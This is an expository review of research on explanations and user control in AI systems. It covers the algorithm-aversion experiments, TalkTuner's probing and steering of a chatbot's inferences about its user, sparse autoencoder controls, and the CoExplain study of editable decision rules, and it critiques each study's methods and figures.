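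Some people also wanted to try different settings and watch the effects, which Eiband and colleagues take as support for interactive explanations. But the reviews came from people with complaints, and the survey participants were mostly young, with an average age of 24.5. People may also ask for settings because they are familiar with them, while few have seen a good explanation of a news feed. Above all, people wanting control does not mean that it would help them understand the system.

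The main objection to control-linked explanations is that control may make people more willing to accept a system without helping them understand it better. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, provide the best evidence that control can increase acceptance by itself. People often refuse to use an algorithm after learning that it makes mistakes, even if it is more accurate than they are. Dietvorst and colleagues tested whether people would be more willing to use one if they could change its answers.

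Participants predicted American high school students' percentile ranks on a maths test. They had nine facts about each student and earned more if their predictions were accurate. They could use their own predictions or those of a statistical model, which they knew was off by an average of 17.5 points. They also knew which facts the model used, but not how much weight it gave each one. The first study had 288 participants and the second had 816.

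| What people could do if they chose the model | Chose the model in Study 1 | Chose the model in Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 32% | 47% |
| Change 10 of its 20 predictions by any amount | 73% | – |
| Adjust every prediction by up to 10 points | 76% | 71% |
| Adjust every prediction by up to 5 points | – | 71% |
| Adjust every prediction by up to 2 points | – | 68% |

In Study 2, the amount of control made no detectable difference to people's willingness to use the model. People who could adjust its predictions by up to 2 points were about as willing to use it as those who could adjust them by up to 10, even though a 2-point change can hardly correct a model that is off by 17.5 points on average. Those limited to 2 points didn't use all the control they had, changing predictions by an average of 1.3 points.

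The effect also occurred with a human adviser. In a further experiment, some people were offered another person's predictions instead of an algorithm's. The option to adjust predictions by up to 5 points increased the share who used them from 21% to 41% for the person and from 46% to 69% for the algorithm.

In the first round of a third study, with 818 people, Dietvorst and colleagues assigned some people to use the model's predictions unchanged and let others adjust them. Those who could adjust the predictions were more satisfied with the process and thought more highly of the model relative to themselves. In the next round, 30% of them chose to use the model's predictions unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had not been able to adjust them. The people who could make adjustments had learned nothing about how the model weighed the nine facts, so their higher opinion of it probably did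 not come from understanding it better.

In these studies, accepting the model helped people because it was more accurate than they were. In the second round of the third study, the average error was 24.5 points for people who used only their own judgement, 18.2 for those who used the model unchanged, 17.9 for those who could adjust its predictions by up to 10 points, and 20.3 for those who could adjust them freely. People chose their own method, so the groups may have differed in other ways, but Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that participants often made the model's predictions worse. They argue that this loss of accuracy is acceptable if it persuades people to use a model that outperforms them.

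That argument depends on the model being better. Suppose the bank's model is wrong about applicants who have just paid off a loan, and the bank lets the officer move any score by two points. The applicant who scored 33 still falls far short of the 50 he needs, but the officer may now feel that the decision is partly hers and be less likely to question it. Liu and Xu (2025) argue in *Human-controllable AI* that people have meaningful control only if they understand how a system decides and can intervene effectively. The two-point adjustment doesn't show the officer how the model decides, and it is too small to correct the applicant's score.

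Dietvorst and colleagues let people change individual predictions but not the model, and did not show them an explanation. An editable rule gives people more to learn from, so it might improve their understanding as well as their willingness to use the system. But if a bank introduced one and found that its officers liked it and followed the model more often, letting them adjust each prediction by two points might have had the same effect. To find out whether editing improved understanding, the bank would need to test whether officers who could edit the rule predicted the model's decisions or caught its mistakes better than officers who could only read it.

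## A chatbot dashboard that shows and changes the model's view of its user

A chatbot may give different answers to two people who ask the same question, because their earlier messages contain clues about who they are. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, tested this with pairs of conversations that covered the same topics and ended with the same request for five films. One conversation in each pair also contained clues to the user's race, gender or age, such as a Kwanzaa celebration or the slang "no cap". The clues significantly changed the recommendations in 31 of 45 combinations of model and type of user. Users normally cannot see or correct what the model has inferred about them.

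In 2024, Yida Chen and colleagues at Harvard University built TalkTuner, a dashboard beside a chat window. It shows the chatbot's estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, and updates them after each message. The user can also change an estimate and ask for a new answer. This makes TalkTuner a control-linked explanation, whereas writing sliders mainly adjust the text and give users little information about why the model wrote it.

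### Reading an attribute from the model's activations

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, it represents each word or part of a word as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. Each list marks a point in space, just as two numbers mark a point on a map. If the points from conversations with older users tend to fall in a different region from those with younger users, a simple formula can tell the two groups apart.

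A linear probe is a formula of this kind. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results to get a score, and turns the score into a probability:

- score = w · x
- probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−score))

Here x is the vector of activations and w is the vector of weights. Suppose there are only three activations, x = (1, −2, 0.5), and the weights for "older adult" are w = (0.5, 1, −1). The score is 0.5 − 2 − 0.5 = −2, so the probe gives a 12% chance that the user is an older adult.

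Yida Chen and colleagues trained their probes on computer-generated conversations with known user attributes. They added an unfinished sentence to each conversation, such as "I think the age of this user is", and gave the probes the activations at its end. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) used the same sentence with other models, and its probes reached 100% accuracy in the first half of the layers. But some of its introductions stated the user's attributes outright, and real users are often less direct.

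A probe can only classify users into the categories in its training data. The TalkTuner researchers originally included non-binary users but dropped the category, partly because the generated conversations confused gender identity with sexual orientation. The dashboard therefore cannot show a non-binary user's gender correctly. An article from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2025) lists race among the attributes on the dashboard, but the researchers' own descriptions do not.

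### Changing the model's estimate

A probe shows that the activations contain information about the user, but the model may not use this information in its answers. To find out, researchers can change the activations while the model is writing, which they call steering. TalkTuner does this by adding a multiple of a probe's weights to the activations:

new x = x + N × w

N sets the strength of the push. With N = 2, the activations in the example become (2, 0, −1.5), which raises the score to 2.5 and the probability of "older adult" from 12% to 92%. The chat history and the model's parameters stay the same.

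According to Yida Chen's project page, *Demo of our TalkTuner system*, the chatbot recommended more expensive New York apartments and cars as the researchers increased N for high socioeconomic status.

The researchers compared steering with two sets of probes. The reading probes produce the percentages on the dashboard. The researchers trained the control probes on activations at the end of the user's own message, without the sentence added for the reading probes. Steering counted as successful if GPT-4 could tell which kind of user an answer was meant for. Across the four attributes, success rates ranged from 0.93 to 1.00 with the control probes and from 0.80 to 0.93 with the reading probes, so TalkTuner uses the control probes for steering.

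These rates show that steering changes the answers recognisably, but a real user might not get the same treatment, because steering may push the activations further than an ordinary conversation does. The film experiment provides some evidence about ordinary conversations, since it measured the effect of clues before any steering. Clues that suggested a Black user or a child changed the recommendations of all five models, and larger changes in the activations went with larger changes in the recommended films (most correlations were between 0.5 and 0.85). The link was much weaker for clues that suggested a white user, which did not significantly change any model's recommendations.

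Even so, the model may have been responding to the topic rather than inferring who the user was. Someone who mentions playground games might get films about childhood just because of the topic. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate these two explanations.

### What 19 people found

In the TalkTuner study, 19 people used a plain chat, a version that displayed the model's estimates about them, and a version that also let them change those estimates. After six rounds of messages, the estimates of age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. This average excludes socioeconomic status.

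Eight participants were surprised that the model had estimates of them or that these were so accurate. But the participants were highly educated, which makes the 78% accuracy less impressive than it sounds. If all of them had been adults with degrees, a dashboard that always gave those two answers and guessed gender at random would have averaged 83%. The estimates did become more accurate as the conversations went on, which suggests that the probes were detecting real clues. Accuracy was lower for women than for men.

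Most reactions were positive. Eleven people enjoyed the dashboard and wanted to use it in future, and seven said it made the chatbot more transparent.

People also used the controls to run what-if tests. When one participant planning a trip to the Maldives lowered the chatbot's estimate of their socioeconomic status, the chatbot shortened the trip. Others noticed that women got less detailed answers than men. They could not have learned this from the display alone, because a user who sees "female" on the screen doesn't know what the chatbot would have written for a man.

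But a single comparison is weak evidence of bias. Chatbots often give a different answer when someone asks the same question again, so the trip might have become shorter anyway. A more careful user would request several answers at each setting. The dashboard could do this automatically and show which differences appear repeatedly.

Finding stereotypes often made participants trust the chatbot less, which may have been sensible. They trusted it more when its estimates of them were accurate, but that accuracy is a poor guide to the quality of its advice. A chatbot can correctly infer that someone has little money and then give them a worse answer as a result.

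The dashboard made some people uncomfortable or worried about privacy. One pointed out that a person with low socioeconomic status might dislike having to select "low". Someone who wants better answers could select "high" instead, but may then get recommendations they cannot afford.

### Seeing the estimates or changing them

Participants filled in questionnaires after using the plain chat and the version with controls, but not after using the version that only displayed the estimates. Their ratings therefore cannot show whether any improvement came from seeing the estimates or from being able to change them. The sample was also too small and too highly educated to represent chatbot users in general.

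Nobody tested whether the dashboard helped people predict the chatbot's answers. The researchers could have asked participants, before they altered one of the model's estimates about them, how they expected the answer to change. Someone who expected cheaper hotels in the Maldives but got a shorter trip would have learned that they had misunderstood the model.

Two later experiments tested displays without controls. In the first, *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025), 80 people wrote instructions for a chatbot that offered emotional support. Some, chosen at random, saw a chart of the personality their instructions were likely to produce. The chart, based on the model's activations, covered traits such as empathy and sycophancy (the tendency to flatter or agree with the user).

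Participants' predictions differed significantly from the model's internal scores on 11 of the 15 traits analysed, so they had something to learn from the chart. Yet those who saw it did not revise their instructions more often than those who didn't. They also trusted the chatbot more, which is a concern because the chart measured some traits badly. For example, the researchers varied how strongly a set of instructions encouraged the model to make things up, but these differences explained only 34% of the variation in the corresponding score.

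In the second experiment, reported in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026), 246 participants chatted with a chatbot for ten minutes and then rated it on six traits. One group saw no chart, another saw a fixed chart, and a third saw a chart that changed after every message.

People with a chart gave ratings about 0.36 standard deviations closer to the model's average internal scores than people without one. The changing chart helped more than the fixed one, but it also contained newer information, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of format. Only people without a chart became more confident that they could predict the chatbot's behaviour.

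The ratings are hard to interpret because Karny and colleagues compared them with the same scores that the charts were based on, so people who saw a chart could have done better just by remembering it. The researchers reply that participants had to combine scores from the whole conversation, but someone who remembered roughly where a score had been would still have had an advantage.

One participant ignored the changing chart, called the chatbot "very kind and empathetic", and gave it the highest possible rating for empathy. The chatbot's internal empathy score had been negative throughout, averaging −0.38 on a scale from −1 to 1. The researchers treat this as the participant's mistake, but the chart may have been wrong instead. The replies did sound supportive, and the researchers had checked the scores mainly against instructions written to produce different levels of each trait, not against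 people's opinions of conversations.

### Why the best probe is not the best control

TalkTuner's percentages and controls rely on different probes, although they appear to use the same ones. When a user switches the estimate of their gender, the dashboard changes the model's activations along one direction but calculates the percentage from another.

A model with only two activations shows why the best direction for reading can differ from the best one for steering. Suppose the second activation measures how formally the user writes. The first also measures formality, but is 2 points higher if the user is older:

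| User | First activation | Second activation |
|---|---|---|
| Younger | formality | formality |
| Older | formality + 2 | formality |

To read the user's age, the probe should subtract the second activation from the first, so its weights are (1, −1). Formality cancels out, leaving 2 for an older user and 0 for a younger one.

To make the model treat a younger user as older, the dashboard should add 2 to the first activation and leave the second alone. If it adds the probe's weights instead, the first activation rises by 1 and the second falls by 1. The difference is again 2, so the probe classifies the user as older, but the activations now match those of an older person who writes less formally. The estimate on the screen changes as the user wanted, but the chatbot's answer may also become more casual.

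In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) found a similar gap in three newer models. They tested a range of directions for two concepts, whether a statement was true and whether a text was positive. The directions ranged from probes that corrected for overlaps like the one above to the plain difference between the average activations for the two groups of texts, which is the (1, 0) direction in the toy model.

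The best probes ranked an example with the concept above one without it 96 to 98% of the time, compared with 60 to 89% for the plain difference. But the plain difference was better for steering truthfulness. When both disturbed unrelated text equally, the best probe affected the model's answers only 21 to 64% as much as the plain difference did.

The results for positive and negative texts were less clear. The best probe steered about as well as the plain difference, and directions between the two worked better than either. Most of this advantage disappeared when the researchers used the same kind of text for reading and steering. Still, the best steering directions generally lay closer to the plain difference than the best probes did. Neither concept was an attribute of the user, so the gap could be larger or smaller in a dashboard like TalkTuner.

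One probe may be able to both read the model's view of its user and change it. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted probes to directions that have a large effect on the model's later calculations. These probes steered the model much better than ordinary ones, and their median accuracy at detecting concepts fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. A dashboard built this way would be slightly less accurate about its users, but its controls would change the same thing that its percentages measure.

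Separate controls can also lead users to think they can change one attribute without affecting the others. In part of their film experiment, Yan and colleagues used conversations with clues to two attributes and tried to remove the influence of one. Films associated with that attribute became significantly less common in 7 of 18 tests, and the other attribute's influence stayed unchanged in only 3 of those 7.

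In the clearest success, removing the gender direction from the model Mistral reduced the share of gender-associated films by 17 percentage points and barely affected race-associated ones. In a test on another model, Qwen3-8B, the share of race-associated films fell by 13 points and that of age-associated films by 10. TalkTuner adds a direction instead of removing one, but it could also change attributes the user didn't mean to change. The person who lowered their socioeconomic status on the dashboard before getting a shorter trip may also have changed the model's estimate of their age or education.

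### Controls with readable labels

To train a probe, someone has to choose an attribute and collect labelled examples of it. A sparse autoencoder needs neither step. It is a second neural network that learns to express a model's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Many of these features seem to match recognisable concepts, so a designer might hope to label them and turn each into a control.

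Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested whether autoencoders with more understandable features also give better control over a model's output. They trained 90 autoencoders on three language models. To measure interpretability, they had another AI describe each feature and use the description to predict which texts would activate it. To measure control, they amplified features while the model was writing and had an AI judge rate whether the text expressed the feature's concept, followed the instruction and read fluently.

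The two measures were only weakly related, with a rank correlation of 0.30, so in a random pair of the autoencoders, the more interpretable one would steer better about 65% of the time, compared with 50% if the measures were unrelated. Steering was also poor overall, with average scores between 0.13 and 0.17 out of 2 for the three models.

The scores rose to between 0.29 and 0.40 when the researchers used only features that strongly affected the model's choice of next word. They conclude from a correlation of −0.07 that the link with interpretability disappears among the features that steer best. But that correlation is between interpretability and the percentage improvement from selecting features, not how well the selected features steered. An autoencoder could improve a lot and still steer badly, so this conclusion is less well supported than the finding of a weak link overall.

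*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) suggests why an individual feature can have an accurate label but work poorly as a control. Some features closely match the text that activates them but have little effect on what the model writes. For example, a feature might be active whenever a user mentions money, yet amplifying it might not make the model write about money. Its label would accurately describe the input, but someone who saw it next to a slider would expect it to describe the output. Designers therefore need to test what each control does before they label it.

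### Mostly tools for experts

*Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (Huang, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) lists 11 examples of interfaces of this kind and counts only three as tools for ordinary users: TalkTuner and the two personality charts. Most of the others are for researchers and people who audit AI systems. The survey classifies the interfaces by what users can do, which part of the model they access, what that part represents, and what the interface is for.

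| Interface | Main users | What they can do | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| TalkTuner | Ordinary users | See and change estimates about themselves | Control, auditing |
| The two personality charts | Ordinary users | See the chatbot's traits | Decision support |
| Circuit Tracer | Experts | Trace and edit steps in the model's calculations | Understanding the model |
| Assistant Axis | Experts | Limit how far the model drifts from its usual helpful character | Control, auditing |

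TalkTuner is the only one of the three tools for ordinary users that lets them change the model's behaviour. The three tools listed are only examples, and the researchers include people who worked on all three. Still, the list suggests that evidence about how the public would use such controls comes mainly from one study of 19 people.

Huang and colleagues report that ordinary users generally want to know how far to trust a system and how to control it more than how it works internally. This fits the app reviews in which people asked for control more often than for explanations. It also suggests that a list of thousands of features would help most people little, even if every label were accurate.

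The survey describes a hypothetical extension of TalkTuner called Latent Mirror. If an assistant kept suggesting low-sodium recipes, the user could ask why. Latent Mirror might show that the model had inferred a health condition, quote the passing remark that led to this, and let the user suppress the inference. TalkTuner shows only the estimate, so a user who disagrees with it can't tell which message to correct. Nobody has yet built Latent Mirror or tested whether people would understand it.

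Such a tool would also make the privacy problem worse. A company could use the same inferences to target advertising, so Huang and colleagues argue that people should have the right to see, correct and delete them. Users cannot enforce this right themselves, because a dashboard needs access to the model's activations. TalkTuner has that access because it runs on a version of Llama 2, which anyone can download. With most commercial chatbots, only the company that runs the model can build the dashboard. That company could let people correct their age and gender while still using other inferences it does not show them.

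## Editing the rules that explain a model

TalkTuner shows people what a chatbot has inferred about them, but not how the chatbot gets from an inference to an answer. A decision rule shows how a model reaches its answers. In *Editable XAI*, Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026) built CoExplain, which lets people edit such rules. They compared students who could write and edit a model's rules with students who could only read them. They asked both groups to predict the model's outputs (forward simulation), which few studies of control have done.

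### Why editing might help people remember

Chen and colleagues expected editing to improve understanding because of the generation effect, the finding that people remember things better when they produce them than when they read them.

In *The Generation Effect*, Slamecka and Graf (1978) had 24 students go through 100 pairs of words. Some read both words, such as "rapid" and "fast". Others saw "rapid" and the letter f, and had to come up with a synonym. Everyone said both words aloud. Students who had produced the second word were later better at picking it out of a set of three words.

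Slamecka and Graf made sure both groups ended up with the same words. If people could choose freely, they might choose words they already found easy to remember, which would make producing words look more useful than it is.

In another experiment, people were better at recognising the words they had produced, but not the words they had read as cues. If rules work the same way, a loan officer who types a new debt limit may remember that number but not the rest of the model's rules.

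The effect is well established for simple material. *Undesirable Difficulty Effects in the Learning of High-Element Interactivity Materials* cites a meta-analysis of 86 studies with an average effect size of 0.40. But the effect is often smaller when each person either produces all the material or reads all of it, as in Chen and colleagues' experiment.

In *Investigating a mental effort explanation of the generation effect using pupillometry*, Grudzien and Unsworth (2025) had people learn word pairs, some with missing vowels to fill in. When the same 41 people did both tasks, they recalled 54% of the words they had completed and 49% of those they had read. When separate groups of 41 did one task each, both groups recalled 56%. The group that filled in vowels had wider pupils, a sign of mental effort, so they seem to have worked harder without remembering more. But with groups this size, the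 experiment could have missed a small benefit.

Longer material is less promising. *Does text generation improve learning from expository text?* (Schindler and Richter, 2025) reports seven experiments in which people either read passages from psychology textbooks or put the scrambled sentences in order. People who sorted the sentences recalled no more than those who read the passages in any experiment, and significantly less in four, when they answered questions from memory. All four had a time limit, and some people relied on surface clues to sort the sentences, such as by moving examples to the end. Someone editing a rule could take a similar shortcut by changing a number until the accuracy score goes up.

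### From a network to a tree and back

CoExplain links a neural network, which makes the predictions, to a decision tree, which people can read as a flowchart. Suppose the network sorts houses into high and low prices, and the tree asks two questions:

1. Is the building's quality grade at least 9? If so, the price is high.
2. If not, is the living area at least 3,000 square feet? If so, the price is high. Otherwise, it is low.

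CoExplain makes the tree by running the network on many houses and fitting a tree to the network's predictions rather than to the real prices, a method called distillation. The tree is only a summary of the network, but in the experiment the trees gave the same answer as the network in about 97% of cases.

If a user lowered the limit for living area to 2,500 square feet but the network stayed the same, the edit would only make the summary wrong. EluciDebug, the email program, avoided this problem by using a simple classifier that it could explain accurately. CoExplain instead builds a new network from the edited tree, a step that Chen and colleagues call parsing.

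The first layer of the new network has a "yes" neuron and a "no" neuron for each question. Let g be 1 if the grade is at least 9 and 0 if not, and let a be 1 if the living area is at least 2,500 square feet and 0 if not. The "no" neurons are then 1 − g and 1 − a. The next layer has one neuron for each path through the tree:

- high grade = g
- lower grade, large area = max(0, (1 − g) + a − 1)
- lower grade, small area = max(0, (1 − g) + (1 − a) − 1)

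The second and third formulas give 1 only if both conditions hold. The last layer adds the first two paths to get the score for a high price, capped at 1. It uses the third path as the score for a low price.

For a house with a grade of 8 and 2,800 square feet, the edited rule gives g = 0 and a = 1, so the three paths give 0, 1 and 0, and the network predicts a high price. Under the old limit of 3,000 square feet, a would be 0, and the network would predict a low price.

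CoExplain then replaces the sudden jump from 0 to 1 with a smooth curve, because the usual training method relies on small changes having a measurable effect. The curve can make the network and the tree give different answers in borderline cases, although Chen and colleagues describe the conversion as exact. If a house narrowly fails both tests, g and a might both be 0.4. The tree predicts a low price, but the network gives a low price a score of 0.6 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.2 and a high price a score of 0.4.

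### Help from the AI

CoExplain can also suggest improvements to the user's rules. Chen and colleagues added this feature after a study in which 14 students wrote rules by themselves. Most preferred their own rules to more accurate ones from the researchers, but they struggled to improve them and wanted help choosing cut-offs. One said, "the more I focused on accuracy, like, the less I used logic."

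Users can have training change only the cut-offs and keep the questions the same. They can also let the AI reorganise the tree, for example by adding a question about the house's age. CoExplain shows the AI's version beside the user's and lists the changes, and the user can accept all or some of them.

During training, the program tries to make the following total as small as possible:

L = L_data(ŷ, y) + λ_b × L_behaviour(ỹ, ỹ′) + λ_t × L_topology(d̂, d)

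- **L_data** measures how far the network's predictions (ŷ) are from the correct answers (y).
- **L_behaviour** measures how far the predictions of the new tree (ỹ) are from those of the user's tree (ỹ′).
- **L_topology** concerns how many changes it would take to turn one tree into the other (d), counting each question or answer that someone would have to add, remove or alter. The network learns to estimate this number (d̂), because the program cannot train directly on the tree.

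Users set λ_b and λ_t with two sliders. At zero, the AI optimizes only for accuracy and can depart freely from the users' rules. The higher the settings, the more a departure from those rules must improve accuracy.

The last term is flawed as printed, because it penalises errors in the network's estimate of the distance between the trees. A network that made huge changes but estimated their number correctly would not be penalised. To keep the new rules close to the user's, the program would have to penalise the distance itself. The paper may have left out a step.

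### Readers, editors and co-editors

The main experiment had 43 students from a range of subjects. Fifteen could only read the model's rules, 14 wrote and edited rules by hand, and 14 used CoExplain with the AI's suggestions. Everyone did three tasks, in which the model predicted whether a person's income, a house's price or a patient's risk of heart disease was high or low. Each task used four or five attributes.

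Students first received guideline rules for each task, as a stand-in for what someone might know about the subject. Chen and colleagues deliberately made these rules differ from the original model by taking them from one part of the data and training the model on another. They split the house price data between houses older and younger than 50 years, and the data for the other tasks between men and women.

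Readers saw the original model's rules. The other two groups instead wrote their own rules, starting from the guidelines, and the AI used what they wrote. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether being able to edit her bank's existing rules would make a loan officer read them more carefully.

For each of 20 cases per task, students predicted the model's output without seeing its rules, then again with the rules on screen. They then saw the model's output and the correct answer, and the two editing groups could revise their rules before the next case.

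| Correct predictions of the model, without → with its rules | Read-only | Edited by hand | Co-edited with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 66.6% → 77.1% | 80.6% → 87.5% | 81.4% → 91.9% |
| House price | 61.6% → 61.9% | 82.5% → 89.6% | 80.6% → 87.6% |
| Heart disease | 60.5% → 74.4% | 89.2% → 92.8% | 84.4% → 93.9% |

Both editing groups predicted their models significantly better than readers did, and the two groups did not differ significantly. They also felt they understood more. On a scale from −3 to 3, readers rated their understanding of the model's rules at 0.6 on average, compared with 1.9 for students who edited by hand and 1.8 for co-editors. For the model's decisions, the averages were 0.3, 1.7 and 1.4, in the same order.

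People who edited with the AI's help spent an average of 3.4 minutes editing and made 9 changes, while those who edited by hand spent 7.2 minutes and made 14.

Students may have been randomly assigned to only two of the three groups, although the paper describes assignment to all three as random. The 14 students who edited by hand appear to be the same 14 who took part in the earlier study, because they have the same labels and Chen and colleagues say that they analysed the earlier group's predictions with the main results.

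### What editing did to accuracy

People who edit a model can make it worse. Chen and colleagues tested the final models on new cases from both parts of the data:

| | Read-only | Edited by hand | Co-edited with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the original model's kind of data | 78.9% | 59.8% | 69.9% |
| Accuracy on the guidelines' kind of data | 49.5% | 71.4% | 75.7% |
| Changes needed to turn the model's rules into the guidelines | 13.7 | 3.1 | 6.6 |

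Editing the rules by hand lowered accuracy by 19 percentage points on data like the original data, and the AI's suggestions recovered about half of that loss. On data that followed the guidelines, the edited models did better than the original model, though the overall difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

Whether this is a good trade depends on the cases the model will face. If a bank trained its model on applicants from cities and a loan officer knows how farmers' incomes vary, her edits could make it more accurate for a rural branch and less accurate elsewhere. Chen and colleagues describe their data in two ways. In one place, they treat the guidelines' data as the cases the user wants the model to handle. In another, they compare the guidelines to textbook knowledge that does not transfer directly to practice, and treat the original model's data as the real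 world. Under the second description, the students' edits made the model less accurate on real-world cases.

On the income task, one student's first rules were right 66.0% of the time, and the AI's suggestions raised this to 71.8%. The student accepted the suggestions, then made changes that lowered accuracy to 68.6%. More suggestions from the AI raised it to 71.9%, the student's next changes left it at 71.8%, and a last set of suggestions raised it to 73.8%. All of the improvement came from the AI's suggestions, but the student may have cared more about having rules that made sense to them than about a few points of accuracy.

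Chen and colleagues also compared editing with labelling more examples, a more common way to correct a model. For heart disease, a simulated labeller had to label 148 patients before the model followed the guidelines as well as CoExplain's did. At 6.6 seconds each, this would take a person about 16 minutes, nearly five times as long as co-editing. But the simulation used the guidelines to label one patient at a time, while the students could read the guidelines in full before they started. People who can label cases correctly but cannot put their knowledge into a rule might find labelling easier.

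### Predicting rules you wrote yourself

The students who edited rules and those who only read them were predicting the behavior of different models. Each editor's model followed rules that the editor had written, which were usually close to the guidelines, while each reader's model came from data that the researchers had chosen to conflict with the guidelines. Slamecka and Graf avoided such a difference by giving both groups the same words.

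Suppose two students, a reader and an editor, learn nothing about their models and answer every question from the guidelines. If the reader's original model agrees with the guidelines on 60% of houses and the editor's edited model agrees on 85%, they will score 60% and 85%. These figures are invented but close to what students scored before they saw the rules.

People do seem to predict AI systems this way. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, propose that people expect an AI to decide as they would until they see an explanation, and then adjust that expectation according to how closely the explanation resembles the one they would have given. They asked people which of two labels an AI would give each of 89 pictures, and a mathematical version of the theory predicted the answers well (a correlation of 0.86). *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*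 (2025) also found that people project their own choices onto a generative AI, and that they separately expect it to resemble humans in general. In CoExplain, projecting their own choices onto the AI would have helped editors but misled readers.

Chen and colleagues cite interviews as evidence that editing made people think. One student said, "I know the rule well because I created it," and that the AI "thinks" as they do. Both comments fit the generation effect, but they fit the simpler account equally well, because people usually know their own opinions. Some readers had also thought about the rules. One objected that an extra bedroom could turn a high price into a low one, which they could only have noticed by following a path through the flowchart and comparing it with what they knew.

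One student co-editor, who had wondered why the AI gave so little weight to age, said they now saw that age wasn't a strong factor. This sounds more like learning from the AI, though nobody checked whether the student was right. Another co-editor, whose AI kept removing age from the rules for house prices, decided to "just follow the AI and see", which sounds more like giving in.

The results for co-editors are better evidence. The AI's changes left their rules further from the guidelines than the rules of students who edited by hand (6.6 changes compared with 3.1), but co-editors predicted their models' outputs about as well. They must have learned at least some of the AI's changes, unless those changes rarely affected the 20 cases.

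Familiarity also doesn't easily explain why readers scored so low when the rules were on the screen. Anyone who followed the flowchart correctly should have scored about 97%, whoever wrote it. Averaged over the three tasks, readers scored 71%, compared with 90% for students who edited by hand and 91% for co-editors. Readers may have had larger flowcharts to follow, and they had spent no time building them. They could also look at the guidelines, which often pointed to a different answer, and the instructions said that the AI could be wrong and that everyone should use their own judgement.

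Seeing the rules helped readers about as much as it helped editors. Scores rose by an average of 8 percentage points for readers, 6 for students who edited by hand and 9 for co-editors. Chen and colleagues report larger gains for the two editing groups, but this was true only for house prices. On heart disease, readers gained 14 points, more than either editing group, although they had more room to improve. Most of the difference between readers' and editors' scores therefore existed before anyone saw the rules.

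A fairer experiment would pair each editor with a reader who studies the editor's finished rules for the same amount of time, then have both predict the model's outputs. Editors would still have the advantage of agreeing with their own rules, so another group could complete rules they had not chosen. They might see "the price is high if the grade is at least __" with a few example houses that allow only one answer. This task would be the closest match to the original word experiments. If this group predicted the model better than readers of the finished rules, producing the rules would have helped.

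The researchers could also ask editors to predict the decisions of a model they had never edited. If editing only teaches people about the rules they edited themselves, it will not help an officer who joins the bank after a colleague has changed the debt limit.

### Mistaken edits

If a loan officer raises a rule's debt limit because she trusts one applicant, the model will also approve others she would have refused.

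CoExplain offers some protection by showing how accurate the rules are and suggesting corrections. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this does not solve the problem, because overconfident people can reject good corrections and unsure people can accept bad ones. Students accepted about 90% of the AI's changes. One student said they had not insisted on their own structure because they expected the AI's to be better. The suggestions may well have been good, but the experiment included no deliberately bad ones, so we cannot tell whether students would have noticed them.

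Some users did object to the AI's changes. A student working on house prices complained that the AI had dropped bathrooms and bedrooms from the rules, and another doubted a large change to the cholesterol cut-off. CoExplain lets users lock a cut-off to protect it from changes, but this also keeps a wrong cut-off in place.

A bank would also have difficulty with accuracy scores because it knows whether the people it lent to repaid their loans, but not whether the people it refused would have. If it has always refused applicants with debts above a fifth of their income, it cannot tell from its records whether raising the limit is a mistake. The bank could try the new limit on a few applicants first, or have a second officer review any edit that changes many decisions.

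### Models too large to edit

Chen and colleagues limited their trees to four questions in a row, which allows at most 15 questions and 16 endings. The matching networks had about 150 neurons. A full tree with ten questions in a row has 1,023 questions, and its network has 20,460 neurons. A computer can easily run a network that size, and each applicant would still answer only ten questions, but an officer could not review all 1,023 before making a change.

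They suggest splitting a large model into parts that people can edit separately. As a demonstration, they turned a textbook's nine steps for reading heart traces into nine small trees, each with its own network. The system was 92% accurate at choosing among 21 diagnoses, of which a patient could have several. If this figure counts each diagnosis separately, even a system that always answered "no" would be 95% accurate for patients with one diagnosis. Nobody edited these trees in a user study, so it is unclear whether people could follow how changing one step affects the others.

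Another option is to edit only the part of the model that is wrong. *User Driven Model Adjustment via Boolean Rule Explanations* (2022) describes a system in which users change a few rules and the trained model still makes the other decisions. The officer's new debt limit would override the model for applicants whose debts are between a fifth and a quarter of their income. The bank would not have to retrain the model or turn all of it into rules.

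Some systems build the correction into the model instead. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) describes a method called FROTE, which creates artificial examples that follow the user's rule and resemble the existing data, then trains the model on them. Again, the rule only has to cover the cases that need correcting.

Both approaches let people control a model that is too large to read, but show them less of it. The same overview warns that explanations drawn from an unrepresentative set of cases can lead users to trust a model whose logic is wrong for other cases. An officer who has patched the debt rule may correctly predict outcomes for applicants near the limit and still know nothing about how the model treats the self-employed.
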